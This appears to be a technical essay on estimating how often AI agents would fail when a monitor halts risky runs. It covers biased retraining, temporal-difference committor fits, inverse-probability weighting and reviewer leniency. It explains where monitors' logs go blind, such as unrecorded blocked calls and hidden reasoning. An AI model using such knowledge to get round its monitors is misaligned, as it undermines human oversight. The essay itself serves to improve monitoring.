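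One of their simulations used a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. They divided the records into ten intervals, trained the model on one, and simulated its use in the next by changing a set share of correctly predicted deaths to survivals. Then they retrained the model, reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process. The lowest nonzero share was 5% and the highest was 75%.

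At the 5% setting, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

Labeling stopped runs as safe would produce this underestimation, but the loss is surprisingly large. In the walk, a monitor that stopped only 5% of the runs reaching 7 would lower the estimate at the start from 0.30 to 0.285. A second change to the labels in the simulation probably explains part of the difference. To represent neglect, Vaid and colleagues recorded as deaths 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive. Those patients had looked healthy, so the threshold must drop a long way to catch 90% of recorded deaths, and many survivors then get flagged.

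The results at higher settings fit this explanation. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors averted 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they averted 50%. Going from 5% to 50% reduced specificity less than going from zero to 5% had, while the rate of neglect was the same throughout. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says that the findings extend to predictive models in general. The bias should have the same direction in agent monitors, but the hospital figures are not a reliable estimate of its size, because halting a run has no obvious equivalent of neglect.

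### Keeping the old runs

Each refit so far has used only data from the latest round. An operator can also keep the earlier data, including the runs recorded before the monitor existed. Suppose there are 1,000 of these earlier runs, all with true endings, and each later round adds another 1,000.

With safe labels and a perfect monitor, the old failures prevent the estimate from suddenly collapsing to 0. After the first monitored round, the estimate at the start is 0.15. At state 7, the pooled data contain 857 arrivals and 300 failures, which gives 0.35, but the estimate at state 8 stays at 0.8 because no monitored run has reached it. The alarm therefore moves to state 8, and a round later to state 9. After the third round the alarm disappears, and the estimate at the start has fallen to 0.075. From then on, the estimate at the start never changes by more than 0.05 in a round, whereas without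 the old data it jumped between 0 and 0.30.

The swing is smaller, but the long-run failure rate averages 0.23, compared with 0.15 when the operator used only the latest round. Once the pool contains many stopped runs labeled safe, it takes several rounds of real failures to outweigh them. The monitor raises no alarm for three rounds, raises one at state 9 for a single round, and then stops again. In the long run, it raises no alarm in seven rounds out of nine. Starting with 10,000 old runs instead of 1,000 keeps an alarm in place for six rounds instead of three, but then it disappears too.

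Pooling helps more with failure labels. The first refit moves the alarm from 7 to 6 instead of 5, and the alarm does not reach 4 until the ninth round. It reaches the start after 40 monitored rounds instead of three. Adam and colleagues found a similar effect in the 2020 simulation. The false positive rate rose fastest when they updated the model only on the latest batch, and refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. The rate rose most slowly when they kept the original training data.

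In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues varied how often they updated a model that predicts people's income. When they kept all the data, updating every 500 samples did no more damage than updating every 2,500. When they kept only the latest 5,000 samples, frequent updates were clearly worse, because the original, correctly labelled data eventually all dropped out.

An agent's old runs are useful only while the agent still behaves as it did when they were recorded. A new model or set of tools changes the committor itself. If runs from before and after the change are pooled, the earlier runs shift the estimate towards the old agent's committor, and the later runs shift it towards the value implied by the labels given to stopped runs. The operator cannot separate these two errors using the pooled estimate alone.

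### Dropped runs and alarms that never move

If the operator instead drops the stopped runs when pooling, they add nothing to the data for state 7, so the estimate there remains 0.7 and the alarm stays in the right place. The estimate at the start still falls, to 0.19 after one monitored round and below 0.05 after ten, because every round adds 571 safe runs and no failures. The operator could therefore badly underestimate how often the agent would fail without the alarm.

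Dropping stopped runs also keeps a misplaced alarm in place. Suppose a few unlucky early runs put the estimated committor at state 5 at 0.7, when the true value is 0.5. The monitor then stops every run that reaches state 5, the operator drops them all, and no later run can correct the estimate.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies this problem in lending, another case of selective labels. In one simulation, a group made up 15% of applicants, but the initial training data contained no members of the group who had repaid a loan. The lender kept retraining its approval model on new repayment records, but still refused every applicant from the group in every round.

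A single change of policy can have the same result. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that adjusted its approval criterion once, in the first period, and found that the model refused the whole group in every later round. The model's AUROC on an unbiased sample was 0.638, compared with 0.756 when the lender made no adjustment. Accuracy computed from the lender's own records showed no such loss. An operator who tightens an agent monitor for a few weeks after an incident, and retrains it on data from those weeks, could likewise make the stricter alarm permanent. As one safeguard, Chien and colleagues consider randomly approving some refused applicants, which corresponds to letting some flagged runs continue.

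Dropping nevertheless did well in the hospital studies. Adam and colleagues got their best results in 2020 by removing from the new data every patient the model had flagged, and the same method worked best again in 2022. Part of the benefit may be unrelated to altered labels, since dropping flagged patients in the 2020 study improved the AUROC even when the labels were correct. Vaid and colleagues had more mixed results. They tried two corrections, one of which was to remove the patients whose treatment had changed, and neither restored the lost specificity.

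Another reason not to expect the same success with agents is that dropping a stopped run also discards its earlier steps. The model in the studies by Adam and colleagues scores each patient once, and whether a patient stays in the data depends only on the model's inputs at that moment. Unflagged patients are therefore still representative of others with the same readings, and the original training data cover the rest. If an operator drops an agent's run because the monitor stopped it at step 50, steps 1 to 49 are lost because of something that happened after them. Those steps contain correct information about how the agent moves between states below the alarm threshold, and an estimator can use them if it doesn't require the outcome of each run.

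## What truncated runs can still teach

The one-step equation, q(x) = E[q(next state) | x], relates committor values at neighbouring states and does not depend on how any run ended. An operator can therefore fit a committor to steps instead of outcomes, using steps from both stopped and finished runs.

### Steps instead of endings

In the walk, 1,000 monitored runs contain about 12,000 steps, and about 5,700 of those come from the 429 stopped runs. From each state between 1 and 6, half of the recorded steps go up and half go down, as they would without a monitor, because the monitor acts only after a run reaches 7.

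This is true only if the operator keeps the stopped runs. The runs that finished safely never reached 7, so their steps lean downward. Only 37.5% of their steps from state 3 go up, and none from state 6 do. Counting steps in these runs alone therefore gives the wrong transition probabilities too.

If there are few states, the operator can estimate a table of transition probabilities by counting the recorded steps, as ProbGuard does with complete runs, then use the table to solve for the committor. Chemists call such a table a Markov state model.

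Learning from steps is also efficient when failures are rare. Estimating a committor of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% by counting failures takes about 100,000 complete runs. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved that an estimator based on transitions can need far less data. The number of transitions it needs for a fixed relative accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of states, even where the relative error of direct counting grows exponentially. No single run has to go all the way to B, as long as the recorded steps from different runs connect to form a path there.

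*Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) describes how chemists simulated a pair of joined insulin molecules in 5-nanosecond fragments, 94 microseconds in all. They estimated that the pair takes about 100 milliseconds to separate, about a thousand times longer than all their data. But they could start fragments anywhere, including deep in the transition, and an operator with a monitored log cannot choose starting points this way.

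### Committors from short trajectories

Agents have far too many states for a table. Strahan, Finkel and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data*, used a neural network instead. They treat the committor as the solution of a Feynman-Kac equation, a type of equation that gives the expected value of a future quantity as a function of the present state. Their version looks ahead by a fixed time τ, or until the trajectory reaches A or B if that happens sooner:

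q(x) = E[q(state at that time) | x].

The equation is exact for every τ, so τ can be much shorter than a typical run.

The training data come from many chosen starting states, with two independent short simulations run from each. If u is the network's current estimate of the committor, each simulation gives a residual, u(end) − u(start). The loss is the average product of the two residuals, plus a penalty where u differs from 0 on A or from 1 on B.

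Squaring a single residual counts ordinary randomness as error. In the walk with its correct committor, a step from state 3 changes q by +0.1 or −0.1, so the squared residual is always 0.01 even though the equation holds exactly. If we instead multiply the residuals from two independent steps from state 3, the product is +0.01 half the time and −0.01 the other half, which averages to 0. Aristoff and colleagues minimise a squared difference, but their method requires a time-reversible system and data weighted to its equilibrium distribution. An agent that deletes files and sends emails is not time-reversible, so I don't expect that loss to suit agent logs.

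Strahan and colleagues first tested the method on a particle moving randomly over a standard two-dimensional landscape with several valleys, which they rolled up in three dimensions to disguise its shape. As they wound the roll tighter, a Markov state model with 300 groups of states lost accuracy because single groups began to span neighbouring layers, while the network stayed accurate. However, the network failed at every τ when the starting states clustered in the valleys and almost none lay between them.

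A harder test used a 75-variable model of the winds around the North Pole, with a strong polar vortex as A and a weak one as B. The change from strong to weak takes more than 1,000 days on average, and no training simulation lasted longer than ten days. The network's predictions still agreed well with the frequencies in a single simulation of 500,000 days. However, the training data required a lot of computation, since the final 270,000 pairs of simulations total as much as 5.4 million simulated days.

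An agent log has only one continuation from each state, and Strahan and colleagues acknowledge that needing two continuations is an obstacle for many data sets. *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation* (2023) presents a method that needs only one. The network's current estimate at the end of a segment becomes the training target for the start of that segment, and the fitting repeats until the estimates settle. On a small peptide, the estimates from a network trained on 6,910 simulations of 20 nanoseconds closely matched the frequencies in 20 simulations, each 250 times longer.

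### A cut is not an ending

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of procedure temporal-difference learning and use it to estimate a state's *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward. Weare and Dinner point out that the committor is this value when reaching B earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward.

These researchers often stop training episodes at a time limit, so they also have to decide what a cut means. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a termination, where the task itself ends, from a cut imposed for some outside reason. After a termination, no future reward remains. After a cut, the learner should use the estimated value of the last state. For a committor, the training target for a state x after a step to x′ is therefore:

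- 0 if x′ is in A;
- 1 if x′ is in B;
- the current estimate of q(x′) otherwise, including when the monitor stops the run at x′.

Labeling stopped runs safe or failed breaks this rule, because it treats the alarm as an ending worth 0 or 1.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and each episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as the end of the task always went for the nearer goal. An agent that instead counted the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped learned to go for the more valuable goal. A simulated one-legged robot trained the same way, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

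The rule also applies to segments longer than one step. Suppose an operator looks two steps ahead from state 6 in the walk. Half of the segments hit the alarm after one step. If the operator discards these as incomplete, all the remaining segments begin with a step down, and the fit makes state 6 no riskier than state 4. Keeping the cut segments, with the estimate at state 7 as their end value, gives the correct equation, q(6) = ½ q(7) + ¼ q(4) + ¼ q(6).

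Pardo and colleagues consider their rule valid for any cause of early termination, provided that predictions are reliable at the states where runs are cut off. A time limit usually allows this, because other episodes often pass through the state where one times out. But if a monitor always stops runs at 7, no run continues from there.

Work on interruptible agents has a similar requirement. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Q-learning, a common temporal-difference method, can learn what would be best if no more interruptions occurred, provided the interruption schedule sometimes leaves the agent alone.

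### The unknown constant at the alarm

In the walk, q(0) = 0 and the one-step equations at states 1 to 6 put the committor on a straight line,

q(i) = c · i/7,

where c is the committor at the alarm state. No equation in the log determines c. Every value from 0 to 1 fits the 12,000 steps equally well, so the log places the start value between 0 and 3/7 and gives no further information. The true values are c = 0.7 and q(3) = 0.3.

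More runs would not help, because with the alarm at state 7, the original walk produces logs statistically identical to those of two other walks with different committors. Both match the original up to state 6. One steps up two times in three from states 7, 8 and 9, and its committor is 0.89 at state 7 and 0.38 at the start. The other steps up only one time in three from those states, and its values are 0.33 and 0.14.

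Software will return a number anyway. An algorithm that stores one value per state never updates state 7, so an initial guess of 0.5 stays there and gives an estimate of 0.21 for the starting state. A neural network could do worse by learning a committor of 0 everywhere, which satisfies every equation in the monitored log of the walk because the log contains A but never B. The training loss would be zero, which an operator could easily mistake for success. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) warns that a constant function minimises a related loss when too few training samples lie near the boundaries.

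The log does determine the ratios between the states' risks. State 6 is twice as risky as state 3 for any nonzero c, so an operator can still rank the states below the alarm.

Real agents raise alarms in many different states, and then even the ranking may be uncertain. The general formula is

q(x) = P(B before any alarm | x) + Σ P(first alarm is at a | x) q(a),

where the sum runs over the alarm states a. The log provides every probability on the right except the q(a). If two states lead to different alarms, which of them is riskier can depend on those missing values. The overall failure rate needs less: only the average of q(a) over the runs that raised an alarm.

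### Worst-case bounds

The true failure rate lies between the share of runs that failed on record, which assumes every q(a) is 0, and that share plus the share that the monitor stopped, which assumes every q(a) is 1. The "safe" and "failure" labels gave these same two numbers earlier, and although they are poor estimates of the true rate, they are correct bounds on it. For ProbGuard's household agent, the bounds are 2.6% and 90%, and the unmonitored rate of 40.6% lies between them.

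The range of possible failure rates is as wide as the share of runs stopped. If a monitor stops 1% of runs, the range is one percentage point wide, which is narrow enough when the failure rate of concern is 5% but too wide to be useful when it is 0.01%.

Narrowing the range takes outside information or an assumption. In the walk, some possibilities are:

| What the operator adds to the log | Range for the start value |
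|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.43 |
| Steps from state 7, recorded when the alarm was at 8 | 0 to 0.375 |
| A known committor of 0.8 at state 8, and monotonicity | 0 to 0.34 |
| 200 runs from before the monitor existed | 0.26 to 0.34 |

Runs recorded with a looser alarm extend the straight line by one state. The committor at the start is then 3/8 of q(8), and because q(8) is at most 1, it cannot exceed 0.375.

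*Monotonicity* means that the committor never falls as the monitor's score rises. Assuming it adds nothing by itself, since every line c · i/7 already rises. It helps once the operator knows the committor somewhere above the alarm, perhaps from tests that started the agent there, because c can't be larger than that value. The assumption fails if the score puts states in the wrong order. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden command, which the sandbox blocks every time, might score higher than one that has just found a working password, yet be less dangerous.

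The old runs help most. About 86 of the 200 reach state 7 and 60 of those fail, so c, the probability of failure from state 7, is about 0.70, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. If many monitored runs have already given a precise alarm rate, multiplying it by c puts the start value between 0.26 and 0.34. The 200 old runs alone would give a wider range, from 0.24 to 0.36.

The agent may have changed since c was estimated. If a model update raised c to 0.9, the true start value would be 0.39, outside the range, and no monitored run would show the change. The operator can compare the steps below the alarm before and after the update. A difference is a good reason to distrust the old c, but finding none doesn't rule out a change above the alarm.

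Taking c from the monitor's own score cannot correct an error in that score. The truncation rule takes c from the score by default if the old committor provides the estimate at the cut. The result is more stable than with either label. The refit returns 0.7 at state 7, so the alarm neither moves gradually towards the start nor stops firing. But if the true value were 0.5, the refit would still return 0.7 in every round. Correcting the error requires measuring c, for instance by letting a random share of flagged runs continue.

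### Two conditions that agents can break

Learning from individual steps requires that the recorded state include everything relevant to the run's future and that the monitor act only on recorded information. Both conditions are hard to guarantee with language-model agents.

A coarse record can bias the committor estimate even when no runs are truncated. Suppose the operator of the walk has complete, unmonitored runs but records only whether the state at each step is low (1 to 3), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 9). Counting steps between these groups and solving the equations gives a committor of 0.55 for the high group, so an alarm set at 0.7 would never go off. The true average over the steps spent there is 0.77. The estimate is too low because the model treats a run that has just arrived at 7 the same as one that has climbed to 9, and so overestimates how easily runs fall back.

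ProbGuard's abstract states are groups of this kind. Huang and colleagues instead score the entire transcript so far, which omits less but depends on how well the network generalises. Even a full transcript may not record that another process has changed a file, or how many steps are left in the budget. Pardo and colleagues found that a learner that can't see the remaining time gets conflicting targets for what looks like the same state, and learns an inaccurate average of them.

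The operator can check whether the recorded state is sufficient by varying the segment length τ. Weare and Dinner note that if it is, the estimate should not depend on τ. In the grouped walk, the estimate would rise from 0.55 with one-step segments to 0.77 with segments long enough to finish every run. If the check fails, the operator can add recent observations to the state or correct the equations for memory. Lorpaiboon, Guo and colleagues (2023) made this correction in *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory* and reduced the segment length needed by as much as a factor of ten. On a monitored log, though, longer segments hit the alarm more often, and the check cannot detect memory above the alarm.

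Weare and Dinner warn that training a flexible model, such as a neural network, on its own estimates can diverge in the worst case if the data are distributed differently from the system's natural behaviour. Monitored logs differ in this way because the monitor cuts off the later part of risky runs.

The second condition fails when a monitor checks a tool call before it runs and the log omits the blocked call. Suppose the monitor in the walk stops any run that is about to move from 6 to 7. Every recorded step from 6 then goes down, so the one-step equation gives q(6) = q(5), and the other equations force the committor to 0 everywhere. The operator would conclude from the log that the agent never fails, but if the blocked steps were recorded, the operator would know only that the start value lies between 0 and 0.43.

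The same can happen if the monitor reads reasoning text that isn't stored, or if a user stops a session because of something they know about the task. Such hidden information also biases the weighting methods in the next section.

### What to log at each alarm

Most of the following is easy to save when the alarm fires and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later:

- The full state, in a form that someone can restore and restart. This includes the transcript, any proposed action, the files and databases, open sessions, the remaining budget, and the versions of the model and its tools.
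- The monitor's score, at every step as well as at the alarm, with whatever the monitor read to compute it.
- The threshold in force at that moment.
- The monitor version, so that nobody pools runs stopped under different rules by accident.
- The pass probability, meaning the probability, given what the monitor saw, that a flagged run is allowed to continue. For a monitor that always stops flagged runs it is 0, and that is worth recording too.
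- The action taken: whether the run was halted, paused, warned or released, who decided, and how long any override lasted.

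## Correcting for selective labels by weighting and imputation

Some flagged runs reach an ending even without a planned experiment, because monitors miss things and one reviewer releases a session that another would have ended. An operator can use these runs to estimate the committor at the alarm, which can't be determined from the steps below the alarm. The operator can give the runs that got through extra weight, so that they also represent the stopped ones, or can impute the missing outcomes, which means filling them in from a model or from expert judgement. Both methods depend on why those particular runs got through.

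### Weighting the runs that got through

The monitor that misses one alarmed run in five gives every alarmed run a pass probability of 0.2. Of 1,000 runs, 429 raise an alarm, and 86 of those continue, of which 60 fail. Each of the 86 represents five alarmed runs, itself and four stopped ones, so the operator counts it five times. The 571 runs that never raised an alarm count once. The 60 failures therefore count as 300, and the committor estimate at the start is 300/1,000, or 0.30, which is correct, whereas labelling the stopped runs safe gave 0.06.

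This is inverse-probability weighting. Let Y be 1 if a run would fail when left alone and 0 otherwise. Let O be 1 if the log shows the run's own ending and 0 if the monitor stopped it. Let p(H) be the probability of seeing the ending, given the recorded history H at the time of the decision. The estimate is the average of OY/p(H) over all runs, with stopped runs contributing 0. If the decision is unrelated to Y among runs with the same history, then

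E[OY/p(H) | H] = p(H) · E[Y | H] / p(H) = E[Y | H],

and averaging over histories gives the failure rate of the agent left alone. The derivation needs overlap, since it divides by p(H). It also needs the log to contain everything that links the decision to the outcome, a condition that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls selection on observables.

To estimate the committor at a state, the operator uses the runs that reached it and weights them only for decisions made from that state onward. At state 6, this gives 300 weighted failures in 500 runs, or 0.60. At state 8, every weight is 1 because this monitor never acts twice. To retrain a neural network, the operator multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

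Without a designed experiment, the operator has to estimate the pass probability. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this is an ordinary prediction problem, because the record includes every decision, even when the outcome is missing. But the estimate has to match the monitor version that was running, because the pass probabilities change with every retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalises this retraining loop, in which each published model determines which outcomes appear in the next batch of data.

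Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 complete runs, the standard error of the start value would be 0.014. With 1,000 monitored runs and weights of 5, it is 0.038, about the same as with 150 complete runs.

### Runs with several alarms

A monitor that acts repeatedly can cut runs at many different times. A run then reaches its ending on record only if it passes at every alarm, so the probability of seeing that ending is the product of the pass probabilities along the way. The weight is

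1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ),

where each p may depend on everything recorded up to that alarm. Statisticians call this *inverse probability of censoring weighting*. A run's weight grows each time it passes an alarm, so that at any moment the runs still going represent all those that would still be going without the monitor. A run that is later stopped still contributes its earlier part, with the weight it had at the time.

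The product can make the estimate useless in practice. Suppose the monitor in the walk checks the run on every visit to 7 and passes it one time in five. A run that passes three checks has a weight of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Without the monitor, a run that reaches 7 visits it 4.2 times on average, and failures after four or more visits account for 44% of the true failure rate. If each log covers 1,000 runs, only about one log in 17 would contain such a failure. The other logs give about 0.17 on average instead of the true 0.30, and a log that does contain one gives far too high a value. The estimator is unbiased, but its variance is infinite unless the pass probability exceeds 16/21, or about 0.76. This threshold is the chance that an unmonitored run at 7 returns there.

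The one-step equation avoids this problem if the pass probability depends only on the recorded state. The steps after a pass are then ordinary agent steps and need no weights. In this example, 1,000 runs contain about 100 recorded steps from state 7, 67 from state 8 and 34 from state 9. Solving the one-step equations with these steps gives the start value with a standard error of about 0.03. Censoring weights are therefore most useful when the state is too coarse to predict the run's future but the log still contains whatever the monitor used.

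### Combining weights with a prediction

An operator usually has a prediction for the stopped runs as well, if only from the old committor. Call it m(H). The *doubly robust* estimator is the average over all runs of

m(H) + (O/p(H)) · (Y − m(H)).

The doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction for every run, then corrects it using the prediction errors on runs whose endings are known. Each error is weighted by the inverse of the pass probability, which is the chance that the run was allowed to continue without intervention. According to *Selective machine learning of doubly robust functionals* (2019), the estimate is consistent if either the predictions or the pass probabilities are correct.

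The walk shows what this protects against. Return to the monitor that acts once per run, where the true pass probability is 0.2 and the true committor at the alarm is 0.7:

| Pass probability used | Prediction at the alarm | Weighting alone | Prediction alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

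In the first row, the prediction gives 214 failures among the 429 alarmed runs. The 86 passed runs fail more often than predicted, and multiplying the prediction's total error on those runs by five adds the missing 86 failures. The old committor can therefore supply the prediction without its errors persisting in the new estimate, as they did when it served as the end value for truncated runs.

A prediction also reduces the noise. With the correct pass probability, a prediction of 0.7 lowers the standard error from 0.038 to 0.024, and even the wrong prediction of 0.5 lowers it to 0.025. However, *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) favors plain weighting where the decision is much easier to model than the outcome. This is the case for many automatic monitors, but adding a rough prediction carries little risk if the operator knows the pass probability.

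*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) uses the same estimator to evaluate risk scores on treated and untreated cases together. The estimator protects only against errors in the two models. That protection does not help if every flagged run is interrupted, or if both models lack the same piece of information.

### A fixed threshold leaves nothing to weight

If the monitor stops every run that reaches 7, the pass probability there is 0 and the weight would be 1/0. Software may not report an error, because it only computes weights for runs with known endings. Those are the 571 safe runs, each with a weight of 1, and they give a failure rate of 0. Adding up the weights can reveal the problem, since the total should be roughly the number of runs in the log, and here it is 571 instead of 1,000.

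Smoothing the estimated pass probabilities does not help when the log contains no alarmed runs that were passed. A fitted model might return a pass probability of 0.01 for alarmed runs, but there is no passed run to give a weight of 100. The doubly robust estimator also has no observed errors to correct for these runs, so it returns the imputation model's prediction unchanged.

Randomness elsewhere in the system doesn't create overlap. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an AI design in which one component decides which proposed actions to execute and learns only from those. It can choose randomly among the admissible actions, but any action that scores below the threshold has zero probability of being executed.

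Human decisions can have the same gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. They think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to judge are the ones whose outcomes are never observed.

Thresholds that differ between deployments fill only part of the gap, because no run gets past the highest one.

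### A reviewer who knows more than the log

Now suppose the alarmed runs are of two kinds that look the same in the log. Half would fail with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.9, so the average is still 0.7. A reviewer can tell them apart, perhaps because she knows the project the agent is working on, and she passes 35% of the lower-risk runs and 5% of the higher-risk ones.

| Kind of alarmed run | Number | Passed | Passed runs that fail |
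|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 214 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Graver | 214 | 11 | 9.6 |
| All | 429 | 86 | 47 |

The overall pass probability is still 0.2, so the operator uses weights of 5. But only 55% of the passed runs fail, while 74% of the stopped runs would have failed, so the estimate at the start is 0.24 instead of 0.30.

If the reviewer had recorded which kind of run she saw, the operator could weight the milder runs by 1/0.35 and the more severe ones by 1/0.05, and the estimate would be 0.30 again. Without that record, the doubly robust estimator doesn't help. A prediction fitted to the passed runs would be 0.55, the same as the weighted estimate, because neither accounts for the kind of run.

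We cannot detect this error from the log, because the log would look the same if every run in the group had a 55% chance of failing and the reviewer passed runs at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives only a range of values, for certain loss functions, when the decision-maker sees more than the record contains. To give a single value, it requires overlap and decisions that are unrelated to the outcome given the record.

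An operator can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the hidden information matters. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) develop this kind of sensitivity analysis in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. In the walk, suppose the operator assumes that the odds of failure for stopped runs are between one and three times the odds for passed runs. The start value then lies between 0.24 and 0.32. This range contains the true value of 0.30 because the true odds ratio is 2.3, but nothing in the log supports the choice of three as the upper limit. If the range is too wide to act on, the operator can collect more outcomes, which *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

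### Reviewers who differ in leniency

If an organisation assigns flagged runs to reviewers at random, each reviewer gets, on average, the same mix of mild and serious runs. Differences between their records then come from their decisions, and an operator can learn from those differences without knowing what the reviewers saw.

Suppose a strict reviewer and a lenient reviewer each receive 1,000 runs that triggered an alarm. The strict reviewer behaves as before, passing 200 runs, of which 110 fail. The lenient reviewer passes 75% of the milder runs and 45% of the more severe ones, for a total of 600, of which 390 fail.

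*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced *contraction*, which uses the most lenient decision-maker's cases to test a stricter rule. Suppose an operator wants to test a new score that would pass 300 of every 1,000 alarmed runs. Contraction takes the 600 per 1,000 that the most lenient reviewer passed, removes the 300 that the new score rates most dangerous, and counts failures among the rest. If the score separates the two kinds perfectly, 150 of the remaining runs fail, the same number that would fail if the score made the decisions.

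If the score is pure noise, 195 of them fail, but using it to choose 300 of all 1,000 runs would produce 210 failures. Contraction makes this score look better than it is because the lenient reviewer has already stopped many of the higher-risk runs. The method works best when the new rule would also stop most of the runs that the reviewer stopped.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method is useful for choosing between replacement monitors. It cannot estimate the committor at the alarm, because it cannot evaluate rules more lenient than the most lenient reviewer, and the committor describes a system that lets every case through.

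*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the random assignment as an *instrument*, something that affects whether an outcome is observed but is otherwise unrelated to it. In the walk, the lenient reviewer passes 400 more runs than the strict one and sees 280 more failures. The extra runs therefore fail 70% of the time (280/400), which is the true committor at the alarm.

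This works because the lenient reviewer's pass rates are 40 percentage points higher for both kinds of run, so the extra runs are a fair sample. If she had passed 95% of the milder runs and 25% of the graver ones, the extra 400 would have contained only 240 failures, giving an estimate of 0.60. Chen and colleagues show that the calculation is correct only if the effect of changing decision-makers is uncorrelated with the hidden differences in risk. They consider this assumption too strong for many applications.

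They instead calculate a range for each reviewer. Of the strict reviewer's 1,000 runs, at least 110 would fail, and at most 910 would if all 800 runs she stopped were going to fail. For the lenient reviewer, the limits are 390 and 790. Since both reviewers received the same mix, the committor must lie within both ranges, between 0.39 and 0.79, which puts the start value between 0.17 and 0.34.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on hidden information about repayment, then concealed the outcomes of the refused loans. Inverse-probability weighting on the recorded features did about as well as no correction. Their own methods did better, by a margin that grew with the influence of the hidden information. The version based on ranges beat the exact version even when the simulations satisfied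 the latter's assumption, perhaps because ratios of covariances are hard to estimate.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) extrapolates to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. It applies this method to bail decisions in New York City, where cases reach judges roughly at random. The resulting algorithm, which also removes racial disparities from its inputs, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional algorithm's.

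In the walk, the failure rate among passed runs is 55% at a pass rate of 20%, and 65% at a pass rate of 60%. A straight line through these points reaches 75% when every run passes, above the true 70%. Unless some reviewers pass almost everything, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate. New York judges can be that lenient because the law there expects them to release most defendants, but a developer would have good reason to remove a reviewer who released almost every dangerous-looking agent.

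Random assignment is plausible in a company where each paused session goes to the next free reviewer. It fails if the night shift handles different tasks or if difficult sessions go to senior staff. In the arrangement OpenAI described, users review their own sessions, so each reviewer's leniency is confounded with the kind of work that person gives the agent.

Comparing deployments with different thresholds has a similar weakness. A bank may choose a low threshold because its agents handle payments, so its runs differ from a software company's in more than the threshold. A reviewer may also pass a run but keep watching it and step in later. The recorded ending then reflects that supervision, so the operator is no longer estimating the committor.

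### Filling in outcomes from expert agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a remedy for missing overlap. They model the experts' decisions and find the cases where the chance of seeing an outcome is below a small cut-off. For these cases, they assume the experts are right and use the experts' implied prediction as the label. They can apply inverse-probability weighting to the remaining cases.

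They tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which was known only if a call worker had sent the referral for investigation. With a cut-off of 5%, filling in "no placement" made no difference to overall performance, because the model could confidently predict only a few of the decisions not to investigate. In a second version, they altered the data so that the confident rejections were all correct. A model trained only on investigated referrals then did badly over part of its range, and this was visible only when the test data included the filled-in cases.

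For an agent monitor, the method would label a run "failure" if nearly every reviewer would stop it. This is reasonable for a run that is about to delete a database, but reviewers can also agree that a risk is unacceptable without believing that the run will fail. If every reviewer stopped every run at 7 in the walk, the method would label all the stopped runs failures, which would again give an estimate of 0.43 at the start.

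De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address hidden information. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, is more cautious about expert labels. It evaluates a model separately on cases whose outcome is certain and on cases where only an expert's guess is available, so errors in the guesses don't affect the results for the certain cases.

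### Constraining a model with outside knowledge

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use a Bayesian model in which each patient's risk depends on recorded features and on an unrecorded quantity. The chance that a doctor orders a test depends on that risk and on other factors. Many combinations of these influences could fit the same data, so they add two constraints. The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall disease rate at a known value. The *expertise constraint* requires that certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk.

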